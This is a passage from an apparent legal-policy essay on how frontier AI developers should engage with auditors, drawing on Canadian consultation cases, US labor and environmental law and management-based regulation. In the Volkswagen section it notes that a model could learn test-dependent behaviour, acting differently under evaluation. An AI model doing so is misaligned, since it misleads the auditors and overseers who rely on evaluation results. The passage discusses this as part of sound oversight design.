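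Canadian judges have gone further in describing what a real exchange involves. They start from the "honour of the Crown", the principle that the government must deal honorably with Indigenous peoples, whose existing rights the constitution protects. *Haida Nation v. British Columbia (Minister of Forests)*, decided by the Supreme Court of Canada in 2004, concerned logging on Haida Gwaii, islands off the Pacific coast. The Haida had claimed title to the islands for more than a century, but no court had yet confirmed it. The province argued that it had no legal duty to consult them until a court did. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because the forests might be gone by then.

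How much consultation the government owes depends on the strength of the group's claim and the seriousness of the possible harm. If both are slight, the government may only need to give notice, disclose relevant information and discuss any concerns. If the claim is strong and the possible harm is serious, it owes "deep" consultation, which might include giving the group a formal part in the decision-making and written reasons showing how its concerns affected the outcome. In every case, the government must intend to address the group's concerns substantially, though it doesn't have to agree with the group. The group must not obstruct reasonable efforts to consult it.

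In *Mikisew Cree* (2005), the Supreme Court of Canada set aside the approval of a winter road in Wood Buffalo National Park. The parks agency had held public open houses but had not dealt directly with the Mikisew, who hunted and trapped in the area under a treaty. After they objected, the agency moved the road away from their reserve without discussing the new route with them. The judges wrote that consultation is meaningless if it rules out any accommodation from the start, and that it is meant to do more than let people "blow off steam" before the government does what it always intended.

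Moving the road was a real concession and possibly a useful one, but the agency had guessed at the remedy without asking the people affected, who cared about their traplines as well as the reserve. A developer could make the same mistake by fixing the problem it assumes its auditor has found.

### The Trans Mountain pipeline

Two judgments about one pipeline provide the most detailed comparison of inadequate and adequate consultation. The Trans Mountain expansion would nearly triple the capacity of an oil pipeline from Alberta to the Pacific coast and raise the number of tankers loading there from about five a month to 34. The federal cabinet approved it in November 2016. Several First Nations challenged the approval, and the Federal Court of Appeal (2018) quashed it in *Tsleil-Waututh Nation v. Canada*.

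In a case about an earlier pipeline, the same court had criticized the government for ignoring requests for more time and leaving requests for information unanswered. This time the government extended the process by four months, paid groups to take part and circulated two drafts of its consultation report. The judges found that it had acted in good faith, chosen a reasonable process and not withheld information, but they held that the last phase of consultation fell well short of what the law required.

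The main reason was how officials understood their job. One described the team's mandate as to "listen, learn, understand, and to report up to senior decision makers". They recorded concerns carefully and promised to pass them to cabinet, but they rarely answered them. When the Coldwater band raised the risk to the aquifer that supplied its drinking water, officials undertook to record the issue accurately. Coldwater asked what the point of consultation was if it produced only a summary for cabinet. At another meeting, the Tsleil-Waututh asked whether the government agreed with the energy regulator's view of how likely oil spills were. Officials couldn't say, because they had not brought their risk experts.

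Officials also treated the regulator's findings as settled, although this phase was partly meant for discussing possible errors in them. They wrongly told the groups that cabinet could not add conditions to the project, and did not correct this in the five months after another judgment had made clear that it could. They disclosed their assessment that the project would not seriously affect the groups' rights only in the first week of November, after four of the six groups had held their last meeting. They gave all the groups two weeks to respond, and gave one that asked for longer two extra days. Cabinet then approved the project 20 days before its legal deadline.

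The Federal Court of Appeal concluded that the groups had needed to deal with "someone with the confidence of Cabinet" who could discuss possible changes, at least in principle. It ordered the government to repeat only the defective phase. (The approval also failed for a separate reason: the regulator had wrongly excluded tanker traffic from its environmental assessment.)

Cabinet approved the pipeline again in June 2019. Four First Nations challenged the new decision, and the Federal Court of Appeal (2020) upheld it in *Coldwater*. The two rounds of consultation differed as follows.

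| | Before the 2016 approval | Before the 2019 approval |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' mandate | Mostly to record concerns and report them | To discuss accommodations and agree to them where appropriate |
| Seniority and oversight | Nobody able to discuss changes with cabinet's backing | Teams led by senior officials; a retired Supreme Court judge, Frank Iacobucci, oversaw the work |
| The regulator's findings | Officials were unwilling to question them | Officials accepted that they could go beyond them |
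| New conditions | Officials wrongly said that cabinet could not add any | Cabinet amended the conditions |
| Coldwater's aquifer | Coldwater would have had to prove that another route was better | The company had to justify its route, study the alternative and finish a groundwater study by a set date |

These changes are substantial, and a reader could verify most of them from documents. The outcome also depended on the legal test. In 2020 the judges had to decide only whether cabinet could reasonably conclude that it had fixed the faults found in 2018, and they warned themselves against substituting their own view. They added that the challenge would have failed even under a stricter test. They also gave weight to the fact that more than 120 of the 129 groups invited to take part supported the project or did not oppose it. This seems weaker evidence, since it doesn't show that officials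 listened to the few groups that still objected.

The later judgment also dealt with obstruction by the party being consulted. Coldwater had long preferred a western route that avoided its aquifer. When the company became willing to consider it, Coldwater raised doubts about the route's river crossings and then said that no route was known to be safe. The judges accepted that Coldwater was free to take this position but said it amounted to seeking a veto. They also warned that too strict a test of "meaningful" consultation would create a veto in practice. A duty to engage with auditors could create the same problem if an auditor could always ask for another study and call the developer uncooperative for refusing.

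### Bargaining in good faith

Courts have most often judged whether private parties are dealing sincerely with each other in American labor law. Under the National Labor Relations Act, an employer and its workers' union must meet at reasonable times and bargain in good faith. Congress added that neither side has to accept a proposal or make a concession, so an employer may bargain hard and refuse everything the union wants. But it may not pretend to bargain while intending to prevent any agreement, which is called surface bargaining.

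Real consultation and going through the motions can look alike in any one meeting, so the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, examines the employer's whole course of conduct. In *Atlanta Hilton and Tower* (1984), it listed behavior that suggests bad faith, including delaying tactics, arbitrary scheduling of meetings, withdrawing terms already agreed, bypassing the union, and sending a negotiator without enough authority to bargain. One delayed meeting is weak evidence of bad faith, but repeated delays combined with a negotiator who lacks authority are harder to explain innocently.

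Employers must also be ready to support the claims they make in bargaining. In *NLRB v. Truitt Manufacturing* (1956), a company told the union it couldn't afford a ten-cent hourly raise but refused to show financial evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Board could treat this refusal as a failure to bargain in good faith. Similarly, a developer that rejects an auditor's proposed test as technically impossible should be able to show the auditor why.

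*NLRB v. General Electric* (1969) involved a more sophisticated approach. Before its 1960 negotiations, General Electric surveyed its employees and studied its costs, then presented what it considered a fair offer and said it was holding nothing back for later haggling. It said it would change the offer if the union produced new facts, but it also ran a large publicity campaign telling employees how firm it was. A federal appeals court upheld the Board's finding of bad faith. The company was allowed to make a firm offer and to advertise it, but not to combine the two in a way that left it "unable to alter a position once taken".

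Judge Henry Friendly dissented from that part of the decision, and employers would find it hard to tell in advance where the line falls. Still, the reasoning applies to audits in one respect. If a developer announces a launch date, signs up customers for that day and only then asks for its auditor's views, it has made changing its plans very expensive. Its managers may be willing to listen but unable to act on what they hear.

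### Environmental review and judicial deference

Sincerity matters much less in American environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), opponents of a ski resort in Washington State argued that the Forest Service needed a complete plan for reducing the damage, including harm to a herd of mule deer. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the agency had to discuss such measures in reasonable detail but did not have to adopt them, because the Act forbids "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The agency could have permitted the resort even if it expected the whole herd to be lost, as long as it had examined and disclosed that effect.

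The same court made this limited review more deferential in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah, after preparing an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court set the approval aside because the board had not looked closely enough at the extra drilling and refining the railway might encourage elsewhere. The justices reversed, holding that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable choices about the scope and depth of its study, and that a flaw in the study doesn't always justify undoing the approval.

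The majority favored deference partly because it believed demanding judicial review had led agencies to write longer studies to protect themselves against every possible criticism. Similarly, a developer worried about a lawsuit might respond to an audit with thousands of defensive pages and tell its engineers to say nothing. But if judges defer and ask only whether a document is reasonable, an agency that had already made its decision can win by writing a good document.

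### Five observable signs

The judgments point to a short list of signs that an outsider could look for, though the cases don't share a single legal test. Environmental law supports only the first two signs below and part of the fourth.

| Sign | Where it mattered | What to look for in an AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement before the decision | Gunning's formative stage; *Mikisew Cree* | The auditor's questions and findings arrive while the developer can still change the safeguard, the framework or the launch date |
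| Adequate information | The missing alternatives in *Moseley*; the missing accounts in *Truitt* | The auditor gets the reasons for important choices and the options the developer rejected, as well as the final documents |
| A representative with authority to change course | The note-takers in *Tsleil-Waututh*; the powerless negotiator in labor law | The developer's contact can commit it to a change or can quickly reach someone who will |
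| Reasoned replies | *Haida Nation*; the generic letters in *Tsleil-Waututh* | Each reply deals with the particular finding and gives a reason that the auditor could test |
| Some record of changed positions | The amended conditions in *Coldwater* | Over several audits, the developer has altered some tests, safeguards or plans because of what the auditor found |

The representative's authority may be the most useful sign, because the auditor can check it at the first meeting by asking what the representative is allowed to decide. It also tends to affect the other signs, since someone who can't change anything has little reason to explore an objection and may not know the real reasons for the original decision.

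A record of changed positions is the weakest evidence of real consultation. A developer that changes nothing may have had a poor auditor or good safeguards, and a developer that wants to look cooperative can leave a few small faults for the auditor to find and then correct them promptly. In *NLRB v. Herman Sausage* (1960), an American appeals court made a similar point about bargaining: occasional concessions can help conceal a strategy to make the talks fail. To be useful evidence, the changes should therefore concern something the developer would have preferred to keep, and the record should show that the auditor's finding prompted them.

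### Applying the signs to a developer

The developer in the invented example delivered 4,000 pages late and did not respond to any of the six recommendations, so it would show almost none of the five signs. Its best argument would be about the amount of information, and the Trans Mountain litigation gives that argument some support. The Squamish Nation had to respond to a 15,000-page technical application. It asked for $293,350 to take part in the regulator's hearing and received $44,270 plus one person's travel costs. The Federal Court of Appeal accepted that the funding constrained participation but did not find the consultation unreasonable on that ground. An auditor who complains only about the number of pages may therefore lose.

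Suppose instead that the developer delivers the documents two months ahead and holds a meeting every week. A courteous compliance manager attends, writes down each question and promises to forward it to the launch team. After the audit, the company sends six letters thanking the auditor for each recommendation and stating that it takes safety seriously. The company would get full marks on a checklist that counted meetings, documents and replies. But it has acted much like the Canadian officials in 2016, and a judge applying the Canadian standard would probably find its conduct inadequate.

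American judges could not simply apply that standard to an AI developer. In Illinois, the developer owes its auditor little beyond materials, so most of these signs would not show a breach of any duty. They would be more useful under the FRONTIER Act, which requires the developer to reply within fourteen days. The six polite letters might meet the deadline, but the auditor could cite their lack of specific answers in its opinion on whether the developer's response was adequate. A legislature could also write the signs into a statute, for instance by requiring the developer to name a contact with the power to delay a launch.

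Any such rule would depend on good records. The Canadian judges could see what had happened because government officials took notes at every meeting, sent them to the First Nation for comment and recorded both versions where the two sides disagreed. Nobody disputed the notes' accuracy, and they became the main evidence against the government. An AI auditor under tight limits on note-taking would have far less evidence to show a judge.

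### Experts, rights-holders and private companies

An auditor's claim to be consulted differs from that of a First Nation or a union. Monckton Chambers lists three purposes that Lord Wilson gave for consultation in *Moseley*: it leads to better decisions, avoids the sense of injustice people feel when nobody asks them, and reflects the democratic principle. Only the first clearly applies to an auditor, who has no home or livelihood at stake. The people a dangerous model might harm do have something at stake, but they are not the ones being consulted.

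This weakens the case for copying rules that exist mainly out of respect for those consulted. A developer needn't negotiate a long-term relationship with its auditor or compensate it for past wrongs. However, an auditor's expertise strengthens the case for requiring reasoned replies. People may reasonably never agree on whether a pipeline is worth the risk to a river, because that is partly a question of values. But an auditor's objection that a test used too few attempts, or covered an older version of the model, often has an answer that both sides can check, so the developer has less excuse for a vague response.

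Most of these duties also bind only public bodies. English judges apply the Gunning requirements to councils and ministers, and environmental review applies to federal agencies. In *Haida Nation* the judges held that Weyerhaeuser, the forestry company logging the land, owed no duty to consult, because that duty belonged to the government and came from its constitutional position. A private developer would owe a comparable duty only if a statute or contract imposed one. But the judges in *Coldwater* and *Seven County* deferred in large part because a legislature had given the decision to a public authority. A company deciding whether to release its own product has a weaker claim to deference, although judges may still hesitate to second-guess its engineers.

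Labor law avoids this difficulty because it governs private employers, but it has another. Bargaining is supposed to end in a compromise between opposing interests, and a union can strike if talks fail. An auditor has no comparable leverage and should not trade one finding for another. If a developer persuaded its auditor to drop a serious criticism in return for better access next year, both would have shown the flexibility that labor law encourages, but the audit would be worthless. Lawmakers could still borrow the Board's method of judging the whole course of conduct, but they should limit negotiation to what the developer will do and keep the auditor's findings out of it.

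### Undoing the decision

The duty to consult has force in Canada partly because judges can cancel approvals that follow sham consultation. The 2018 judgment voided the pipeline's certificate, and nearly ten months passed before cabinet approved the project again. The Federal Court of Appeal thought the government could well have avoided this delay and met its original deadline if it had started a real dialogue as soon as the regulator reported.

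Judges do not always order a new consultation when they find the first one unlawful. In *Moseley* they declared the consultation unlawful but did not make Haringey repeat it, because, as UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2014) reports, they thought that would be disproportionate. Parliament has since told English judges to refuse a remedy, with a narrow exception, if the outcome would very probably have been much the same. *Seven County* takes a similar view of flawed environmental studies. A good argument for such limits is that repeating a consultation that could not change anything wastes money and time. But the limits also help a decision-maker that had made up its mind from the start, because it can truthfully say that listening would have made no difference.

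Under American labor law, private decisions can also be undone. If an employer changes pay or conditions without bargaining first, the National Labor Relations Board can order it to restore the old terms and compensate the workers. But in *H. K. Porter v. NLRB* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Board could order an employer to bargain but not to accept a particular term.

A judge who found that a developer's engagement with its auditor was a sham would not yet have an approval to cancel, because neither Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act ties a launch to a completed audit. The federal bill would allow a model to be suspended for the danger it poses, but not for how the developer treated its auditor. If the only consequence is a payment, a company may decide that paying is cheaper than consulting, as P&O Ferries did when it dismissed nearly 800 seafarers in 2022.

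A law could instead invalidate the audit and make the developer repeat the defective part, as the Canadian government had to repeat one phase of its consultation. That would be feasible for a company's documents and procedures, but less useful for a released model, which the developer can withdraw from its own servers but can't recall once outsiders have downloaded the weights. The remedy might also come too late. The appeals court didn't rule on General Electric's 1960 negotiations until 1969, and an AI developer might replace its models many times in that period.

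## Should the duty prescribe a process or a result?

A developer and its auditor can both act in good faith and still be working to a standard that is not worth meeting, so a legislature also has to decide what the auditor measures the developer against. A process-based standard requires certain steps, such as testing every model before release, regardless of the test results. An outcome-based standard requires a certain result, such as a model that gives no real help to someone making a biological weapon, and leaves the method to the developer. Illinois mostly requires steps. The FRONTIER Act would require steps too, but it would also have a licensed auditor judge the largest developers by how much risk remains.

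Regulators in other industries have tried both approaches, and both have failed in ways that an AI developer could repeat.

### Rules about technology, results and planning

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they apply. A technology-based rule applies when the firm acts, and requires it to install a specific device or follow a specific procedure. A performance-based rule applies to the firm's output, such as the pollution leaving a chimney. A management-based rule applies earlier, when the firm plans. The firm must study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them, and usually must follow that plan, but it chooses the controls itself.

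Performance-based rules prescribe a result. Technology-based and management-based rules both prescribe a process, which the regulator writes in the first case and the regulated company writes in the second. A frontier AI framework is a plan that the developer writes, so the duty to publish one and comply with it is a management-based rule.

Food safety regulation is an example of such a rule. American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry processors to find each point in production where they could control contamination, set a limit for it, monitor it, and record what they did when something exceeded the limit. The government requires these steps but lets each firm choose its limits.

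Coglianese and Lazer base the choice among the three on two conditions. If the regulator can easily measure the result, it should usually require the result. If firms are much alike and their technology is stable, the regulator can work out good methods and prescribe them. Management-based rules make most sense when neither condition holds, because the firm then knows far more than the regulator about what could go wrong. That makes them a second-best choice, and they still depend on the regulator being able to recognize a decent plan.

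Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI belongs in this last category, because models have too many uses, and developers change them too often, for a regulator to fix the right design or test in advance. They compare a management-based rule to a dog's leash, which allows movement but needs a person holding the other end. Narrower rules could supplement it, such as requiring a chatbot to mention a crisis line when a user asks about self-harm. They think some form of auditing is necessary because, without continuing oversight, firms may "go through the motions" and write plans only for show.

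Their argument covers AI in general and applies less well to frontier developers. The two American rules on chemical accidents that Coglianese and Lazer studied applied to more than 15,000 and more than 25,000 facilities. The frontier laws apply to a handful of companies that build broadly similar systems. Those systems change quickly, which is a good reason not to prescribe technology. But a regulator with so few companies to watch could read every framework closely, and perhaps approve it in advance. Canada requires fish processors to have their safety plans approved in advance, but the United States does not, apparently because its Food and Drug Administration has too few staff.

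### Why a firm might prefer an empty plan

Coglianese and Lazer also model the firm's incentives as two decisions. The firm first decides whether to plan, which costs it C. At that point it does not know M, its net gain or loss from carrying out the plan, only its expected value, E(M). Without penalties, the firm plans if E(M) is greater than C, then carries out the plan if M turns out to be positive. The law can add a penalty at either stage, and which penalties it needs depends on what the firm would do without them.

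| Would the firm plan unprompted? | Would it then carry out the plan? | What the law has to compel |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan, with enough openness that the firm can't hide what it found |
| No | No | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer think the situation in the last row is probably the most common. Catastrophic AI risk seems to belong in that row, because the developer pays for a delayed launch while other people would suffer most of the harm from a disaster.

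Compelling a firm to carry out its plans can make it plan less. Suppose a firm sees a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million. Its expected gain is $100,000, so it plans if planning costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will then make the firm spend $2 million on it. The expected value of planning becomes 0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million, or a loss of $100,000, so the firm does better not to plan.

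The Illinois Act requires a developer's framework to address ten subjects, including the thresholds at which an AI system's capabilities become dangerous and the mitigations that follow. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and the Act does not say how low a threshold must be or how strong a mitigation must be. An auditor could find that the developer broke any specific promise it made, so the model predicts that a developer mainly concerned with avoiding trouble will cover all ten subjects and promise very little about any of them.

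### Planning rules in factories and food plants

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) provides the best evidence that compulsory planning can change conduct. Fourteen American states adopted management-based rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Bennear tracked just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and found that those under the rules cut their total toxic releases by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by using less of a chemical.

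*The impact of pollution prevention* (2015) estimates that an average source-reduction project cut releases of the targeted chemical by 9 to 16 percent in its first year. This gain is useful but modest, and the estimate is for single projects, not the planning laws.

Bennear's comparison is much better than checking whether pollution fell after a law passed, but states that adopt such laws may differ from others in ways that are hard to control for. The plants also reported their own releases, and *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring could push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify them. An auditor relying on a developer's own count of safety failures would have the same difficulty, since a rising count might only mean that the company had started looking properly.

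Massachusetts did not require plants to carry out their plans, but about 80 percent of the plants in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, according to Coglianese and Lazer. Using less of a chemical often saves money, so plants that had done the study had their own reasons to act. AI developers will sometimes find cheap improvements in the same way. But they may also find that the safest course is to delay releasing a profitable model, and the Massachusetts experience gives little reason to expect them to do so voluntarily.

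In food safety the results are more mixed. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found less foodborne illness after planning rules came in, but Coglianese and Lazer describe poor early enforcement. Federal inspectors visited each fish processor once a year and examined one product line. On about half of those visits the line wasn't running, so they could only read the paperwork. Three years into the program, most fish processors still had plans that broke the rule.

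Meat and poultry plants had government inspectors on site continuously, but the inspectors could judge only whether a plant was following its plan. They lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was good enough. Two of the largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. In Illinois, the auditor will have much the same limitation even if it has the necessary expertise, because the Act does not require it to assess whether the framework is good enough.

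### Leaking houses and diesel engines

An empty plan can't satisfy a rule that requires results. But such a rule works only if someone can measure the result, preferably before any harm occurs.

New Zealand adopted performance-based building regulation in the early 1990s. Builders had to meet goals, such as keeping water out, and could choose how. Water then got behind the walls of many new houses and rotted their timber frames, often years after an inspector had approved the work. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate that put the liability at NZ$11.3 billion, and reports that earlier reviews blamed the performance-based law. According to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, the government replaced the system in 2004 with a more conservative one that was still performance-based. This suggests that officials blamed the use of goals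 less than the way people checked new designs against them, when nobody could observe the real result for years.

Volkswagen had to meet an emissions limit that regulators could measure within hours. Its diesel cars contained software that detected the laboratory test and ran the emissions controls fully only during it. Coglianese and Nash recount in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the chief executive lost his job over the scandal, which also led to a $14.7 billion judgment.

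Makers of heavy truck engines had done something similar in the 1990s. Their engines passed a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. But after some time on the open road, the onboard computers allegedly changed the fuel mix to make the engine more responsive, which increased emissions, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015). The Environmental Protection Agency sued the leading manufacturers in 1998, and they agreed to pay $83 million, the agency's largest enforcement settlement at the time.

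Both limits were clear and numerical, but manufacturers knew the test conditions in advance, and those conditions differed from ordinary driving. AI evaluations can have the same weakness, as the Transluce experiment suggested. Volkswagen's engineers meant to cheat, but a model could pick up test-dependent behavior in training without anyone at the AI company intending it, so even an honest developer might pass its auditor a misleading result.

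An auditor can reduce this problem by varying its tests, keeping some of them secret and checking records of ordinary use. Coglianese's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* recommends that governments compare the full consequences of performance standards with those of the alternatives, which have failures of their own. It does not conclude that governments should stop requiring results.

### Symbolic compliance

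The typical failure of planning rules is symbolic compliance, in which an organization adopts the visible forms a law requires without changing the conduct the law is meant to change. The idea owes much to the sociologist Lauren Edelman, whose *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) examined how employers responded to American civil rights law. The law banned discrimination but left employers considerable freedom to decide what compliance meant. Using a survey of 346 organizations, Edelman traced how they created equal-opportunity offices and written rules. She argued that these were at first visible signs of attention to the law, and that by adopting them employers helped to define compliance. Her data show how the offices and rules spread, but not whether employers that adopted them treated people any better, so the study can't establish that the offices had no effect.

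Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, argued more broadly in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors can't watch everything an organization does, so they tend to check its systems for controlling itself. The organization then learns to produce systems that are easy to check, and the audit may reassure people without telling them much about the work. Power supported this with examples and analysis, not statistical tests. His description fits the Illinois audit quite closely, since the auditor there checks the developer against its own framework and assesses its internal controls.

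American law often treats a company more leniently if it had a compliance program when an employee broke the law. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec argued that this rewards companies for having a program whether or not it works. She reviewed existing research, found little evidence that such programs deterred misconduct, and concluded that many might be window dressing. The lack of evidence is not strong evidence that the programs fail, but it is a good reason not to treat the existence of a program as proof that it works.

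Jodi Short and Michael Toffel gave a partial answer in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, and asked which of those that had promised to police themselves actually improved. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them closely, and less likely if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record to begin with. A formal commitment can therefore change conduct, but its effect may vary greatly between companies.

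This is only moderately encouraging for AI audits. Close state surveillance would probably make frameworks more meaningful, but Illinois gives officials little direct view of what the auditor finds. A compulsory framework is also hardly a voluntary promise by the developer.

### One developer under two tests

Suppose a developer's framework contains this commitment: "We assess each new model for catastrophic risk using methods we consider appropriate, and apply safeguards proportionate to the results." Before releasing its next model, the company asks it 50 questions about dangerous pathogens. A vice president states in a signed note that this method was appropriate. The company adds a filter that blocks the most obvious requests, and outside testers get past it in an afternoon.

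The Illinois auditor would probably have to report that the company substantially complied with this part of its framework, because the company assessed the model by a method it considered appropriate and applied a safeguard. NYU Stern's objection to a framework that says the company "may" consult experts applies here too, because the wording makes a breach almost impossible. The auditor could still criticize the company's internal controls. It could also report a breach if the company had told the public, without a reasonable basis, that its testing was rigorous. But it would have no clear ground for calling the filter inadequate.

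An auditor working under Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act could say that. It would apply the bill's standard, which weighs a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk. The fact that the filter is easy to bypass would count heavily against the company, and the company's careful compliance with a vague promise would hardly help.

The federal verdict could depend on the auditor's estimate of the risk, however. If a model will bring benefits worth $5 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the benefits equal the expected loss when the chance of a catastrophe is 0.5 percent. An auditor that puts the chance at 0.2 percent expects a loss of $2 billion and passes the model, while one that puts it at 1 percent expects a loss of $10 billion and fails it. Nobody can currently measure such probabilities well enough to say which auditor is right, and a developer would prefer to hire the one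 with the lower estimate.

The standard also allows a useful model to carry more risk. If the chance of harm really is 0.2 percent, the company could refuse to spend $10 million on a better filter that would halve it and still pass, because the model's benefits outweigh its risk either way. Refusing looks indefensible, since the filter would prevent an expected loss of $1 billion. The auditor could recommend the filter. A better standard might also depend on whether the developer had left out any cheap and effective safeguard.

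Suppose a second company's framework promises 12 demanding tests before every release. The company runs 11, skips the last because of a broken laboratory contract, and has a filter that withstands weeks of attack. It would probably do well under the federal test. But in Illinois its auditor may have to describe the missing test as a material deviation, in a report that the company must publish. The more careful company would then look worse on paper, and its lawyers might reasonably advise it to promise less the next year.

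### Rewriting the framework before the audit

A developer that writes its own standard can also change it. In Illinois, nobody has to approve the change or find the published justification convincing. If the second company expects to miss the same test again, it can delete the promise before releasing the model and remain in full compliance.

Amending a framework should not excuse an earlier breach of it. If the company skipped the test in October and removed it from the framework in November, the auditor should judge the October release against the October text. The Act doesn't state this explicitly, but the duty to comply with a framework would otherwise have little effect. The company could still skip the test for any release after the amendment without breaching its framework.

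Developers have already loosened commitments of this kind, for reasons worth taking seriously. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its version of a frontier AI framework, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. That month, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The new version also introduced regular risk reports, which gave outsiders some additional information.

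OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, said the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that strict safeguards at one company do less good once a similar danger is available elsewhere. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

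No law yet required an audit, so neither company was avoiding one. But the two methods would have different effects in Illinois. Deleting a pledge is surely a material modification, which the developer must justify publicly. A developer that uses an adjustment clause already in its framework could argue that it has modified nothing, and the auditor might have to treat the weaker safeguards as compliant. OpenAI's conditions would at least give the auditor something to check, unlike a clause without conditions.

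The competitive argument has some merit, because a developer that falls behind may lose its influence over how others behave. But it also lets each company use the others as a reason to lower its standards, and an auditor who sees only one company can't easily check that company's claims about its rivals. A regulator that sees all of them can better judge whether the argument is true.

The FRONTIER Act would limit self-written standards in two ways. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the new Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and to define which changes to a framework are material. A developer could then revise its framework freely as long as it still met the minimum. The amount of protection would depend on how specific the minimum is.

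California faces a similar choice as it implements its own frontier AI law, SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list the level of detail in frameworks among the early design choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. They warn that acting too early may entrench ineffective rules, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. They generally favor trusting companies to design their own practices while giving public bodies the means to verify what the companies claim. This can work only if the claims are specific enough to be true or false.

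Coglianese and Lazer found the same tension in older rules. Massachusetts asked chemical users for "a good faith and reasonable effort" to identify ways of using less. The federal rule on chemical accidents listed eight matters that operating procedures had to cover, from first start-up to equipment inspections. Inspectors find a vague rule hard to enforce consistently, and a friendly inspector can read it in the firm's favor. A very detailed rule is easier to enforce but takes away the freedom to adapt, which was the reason for letting firms plan. Some agencies compromise by keeping the binding rule general and putting the detail in guidance, although firms may come to treat the guidance as binding too.

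It seems possible to be strict about what an AI framework must state while letting the developer choose the tests and replace them as the science improves. A regulator could require each framework to state which models it covers, which tests the company runs before which decisions, what result would stop a release and who has the authority to stop it. The first company's promise to use "methods we consider appropriate" would fail this requirement even before an audit. A rule could also make any weakening of a framework take effect only after a notice period, and require the auditor to list what the developer had removed since the previous audit.

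### Measuring something short of a catastrophe

Judging developers by whether they cause catastrophes would reveal little about how safe they are, because such events should be very rare. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company with a 2 percent chance of causing such an incident each year would have about an 82 percent chance of getting through ten years without one. A company 20 times safer, with a 0.1 percent annual chance, would have a 99 percent chance. Both would most likely have clean records after a decade, and if the more dangerous company did cause a catastrophe, its record would reveal the danger too late to prevent the harm.

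Regulators of chemical plants have the same problem, and Coglianese and Lazer give the low probability of accidents as one reason for requiring plans instead. The Department of Agriculture partly avoids the problem by testing meat for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* in addition to requiring plans. The tests measure contamination, which comes before illness and happens often enough to count. Regulators can't rely only on these tests, because inspectors test a limited number of samples and some meat has to ship before the results are back. But the tests make it harder for a plant to pass on good paperwork alone.

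Several intermediate results could do the same work in AI, though each has a weakness that a developer might exploit.

| Intermediate result | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time that skilled outsiders need to defeat a safeguard | Whether the safeguard resists a determined user | The developer trains against the testers' known methods |
| Share of staged misuse that the company's monitoring catches | Whether staff would notice a real attack | Staff know when the exercise will take place |
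| Time taken to fix a reported flaw, and whether it returns | Whether findings lead to lasting repairs | The developer blocks the exact example and leaves the flaw |
| Unauthorized access to model weights | Whether security works in practice | The company doesn't detect the theft, or doesn't record it |

The legal definition of an incident affects how much of this information anyone collects. In Illinois, unauthorized access to a model's weights or loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer would therefore have no duty to report a serious theft as an incident if it hurt nobody. The federal definition, as summarized by Trahan's office, has no such condition for either event. Near misses are much more common than disasters, so the federal approach would give auditors and regulators far more to learn from.

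An intermediate measure should also reflect something the developer controls. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that the government's *Salmonella* standard for meat processors exceeded its legal authority, partly because it counted bacteria that were already on the meat when it arrived at the plant. The number of dangerous requests a model receives would be a poor measure for a similar reason, because it depends mostly on users. The share of those requests that get a harmful answer is much closer to what the developer is responsible for.

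Even a good measure will probably become less useful once developers know that their audits depend on it, as the truck-engine makers' test did. A law should therefore let the auditor change the measures from year to year, within a range that the regulator publishes. Developers would have some reason to object that they couldn't compare scores between years or know exactly what they had to achieve. Keeping a few tests constant and changing the others would partly address this objection, and a developer that did well only on the constant tests would need to explain why.

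## What happened when earlier laws required audits of digital companies?

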